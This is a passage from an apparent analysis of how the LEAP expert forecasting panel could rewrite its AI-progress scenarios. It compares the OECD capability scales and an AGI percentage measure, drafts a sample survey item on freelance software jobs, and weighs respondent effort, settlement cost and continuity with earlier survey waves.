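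LEAP already has a partial substitute in its written explanations. Murphy and colleagues collected 1.7 million words of them in the first three waves, including over 600,000 from experts and superforecasters. Such explanations can show how a respondent interpreted a scenario. In the economists' survey, for example, one economist wrote that by 2050 AI would probably reach the rapid scenario's level in every scenario, so "slow progress" meant only a later arrival. But respondents mention these assumptions only when they think of them. A direct request, such as "Describe the least capable AI that you would still call moderate", would produce answers that researchers could compare. They could add it to the existing prompt for explanations, which Murphy has suggested using as a low-effort way to collect extra information.

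LEAP has also let respondents supply the options. In one wave, panelists listed AI's cognitive limitations in their own words, and the researchers turned the most common answers into a forecasting question for the next wave. This makes the list of options less likely to reflect only what its writers expect.

### Shared scales

If every survey used the same scale of AI capability, researchers would not need to translate one definition into another. In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published its AI Capability Indicators, nine scales covering language, social interaction, problem-solving, creativity, critical thinking, learning and memory, vision, manipulation of objects, and robotic intelligence. Each scale has five levels, and the fifth corresponds to full human ability. The first ratings put AI at level 2 or 3 on every scale.

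The indicators avoid two problems with LEAP's scenarios by rating each domain separately, so that strong software and clumsy robots don't share a rating, and by including a rating of present AI. A 2026 OECD paper on trajectories to 2030 also covers a wider range than LEAP, with four scenarios that run from stalled to accelerating progress. The lowest is the kind of option that critics found missing from LEAP.

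However, each level is itself a short scenario, so experts would still have to decide which level fits best if AI had an ability from level 4 but lacked one from level 3. Five levels are also coarse for forecasts over a few years. Two people who both expect level 3 in 2030 could have very different systems in mind. The steps between levels may also differ in size.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a finer measure. It defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divides this into ten cognitive domains worth 10% each. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 just under 60%. A percentage is easy to forecast and track, but it doesn't show which abilities a system lacks. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, and a system that was perfect in every other domain would reach 90% without being able to learn a new job.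 The measure also leaves out physical skills, so it could replace the scenarios' descriptions of office work but not their descriptions of robots.

Neither scale is ready to replace LEAP's scenarios. The OECD's scale would work best as an additional question with a published baseline, worded identically in several surveys.

### Rewriting a paragraph of the moderate scenario

One paragraph of the moderate scenario combines freelance software jobs, customer service, and laboratory advances in solar cells or fusion components. A respondent who expects AI to do the software jobs but not the customer service has no way to say so.

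The example below rewrites the software sentence as a separate item. The 30% is invented, because researchers would have to run the test once before the survey to find the real figure.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| AI today | In May 2026, the best AI system METR had tested completed 80% of self-contained software tasks that take a skilled person about 3 hours. In December 2026, the best system completed 30% of the jobs described below. |
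| Jobs | We have chosen 200 software jobs at random from those for which clients hired freelancers in 2025, including jobs the freelancer failed to finish. Each was expected to take 30 to 50 hours. The jobs stay secret. |
| Success | The AI gets one attempt at each job. It succeeds if at least two of three experienced clients, who don't know who did the work, would accept it. |
| Cost | Computing for all 200 jobs may cost no more than the clients had agreed to pay. |
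| Scored question | How many of the jobs will the best commercially available system complete in December 2030? Give each answer a probability: (a) 30% or fewer; (b) more than 30%, up to 50%; (c) more than 50%, up to 80%; (d) more than 80% but less than 95%; (e) at least 95%, but fewer than half of 20 further jobs that take about a month; (f) at least 95%, and at least half of the month-long jobs. |
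| Direct question | Whatever this test shows, what is the probability that AI will by then be able to do at least 95% of freelance software jobs that take an experienced person about five days? |

The sentence about AI today gives everyone the same starting point. Answer (a) covers stagnation, and answer (f) covers AI well beyond the moderate scenario. "Almost all" now means 95%, and short jobs can no longer raise the success rate. The success rule also lets researchers compare AI with people, because the same clients can judge the freelancers' original work without knowing whose it was.

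titotal recommended pairing a direct question with scored ones, and the specimen shows why both are useful even without a panel vote. A system that can really do 93% of such jobs has about a one-in-six chance of completing at least 95% of a sample of 200. Developers might also refuse to take part. A respondent who gives 40% to the direct question and 25% to answers (e) and (f) combined is expecting problems with the test. Someone who gives 25% to both is more doubtful about AI.

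Even with six answers listed, forecasts can still depend on how the range is divided (partition dependence), so half of the respondents should get different cutoffs, for example with three answers below 30% and no cutoffs between 50% and 95%. If the two groups give similar probabilities to "at least 95%", the list probably isn't affecting the forecasts much.

The customer service sentence could become a question about what share of 1,000 real complaints AI resolves without the customer making contact again, compared with the share trained staff resolve. The laboratory sentence is harder to convert. Researchers could ask whether a laboratory in which AI chose every experiment will set a certified record for solar cell efficiency. That is easy to check, but it would miss equally good work on fusion, so this item also needs a panel's verdict.

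LEAP has already asked a question much like the specimen, about when AI would complete METR's software tasks of 8 hours or more with 80% success. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. Because the question specifies the tasks and the success rate, nobody has to guess what "almost all" means or how a panel will vote. The question's weakness is that METR has few tasks of that length.

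### Length, effort and continuity

The specimen expands the original software sentence from about twenty words to more than two hundred. The moderate scenario describes roughly ten separate abilities. Rewriting them all this way would take well over 2,000 words, compared with about 900 for the three current scenarios combined, and respondents would have to enter about 70 numbers instead of three. LEAP's surveys already take the median superforecaster 90 minutes and the median member of the public 29 minutes. The Pew Research Center, which runs a large American opinion panel, aims to keep its surveys to 10 to 15 minutes.

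Researchers can divide the items among respondents by giving each person three of the ten at random. With 231 experts, about 69 would answer each item, which is enough to estimate an average to within about 4 points if answers have a standard deviation of 15 points. But nobody would forecast all ten items, so researchers could not see how one person's forecasts for all ten relate to each other. Keeping the original best-match question alongside the new items would preserve an overall judgment.

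Economic forecasts that assume a scenario are harder to make comparable. Even five domains with six possible answers each give 7,776 combinations, and an economist can forecast growth for only a few of them. Researchers would have to choose combinations that matter, such as excellent software with either poor or excellent robots, or draw them at random, as in a factorial vignette study.

Settling the items also costs money. If freelancers charge $75 an hour and the average job takes 40 hours, the specimen's rules allow up to $600,000 of computing for the 200 jobs, and the month-long jobs could add about $240,000. Actual costs might be far lower, but three clients would still have to judge every result. Using 50 jobs would cut the cost of the main test by three-quarters but double the margin of error.

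LEAP's researchers may worry most about losing continuity. They plan to repeat earlier questions from the panel's second year, and many newer forecasts depend on the existing scenarios. In summer 2026, for instance, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median expert expected 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid. If the definitions of slow and rapid changed, a later survey could not show whether experts had changed their minds about medicine.

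Running both versions in the same wave would connect the old series to the new one. If a random half of the panel gave the old rapid scenario 20% and the other half gave the new one 14%, researchers could add 6 points to later answers to estimate responses to the old question. With 231 experts and a standard deviation of 15 points, that adjustment would have a margin of error of about 4 points. It would also become less reliable over time, because AI may reach the abilities in one version sooner than those in the other. Researchers would therefore have to repeat the comparison every year or two.
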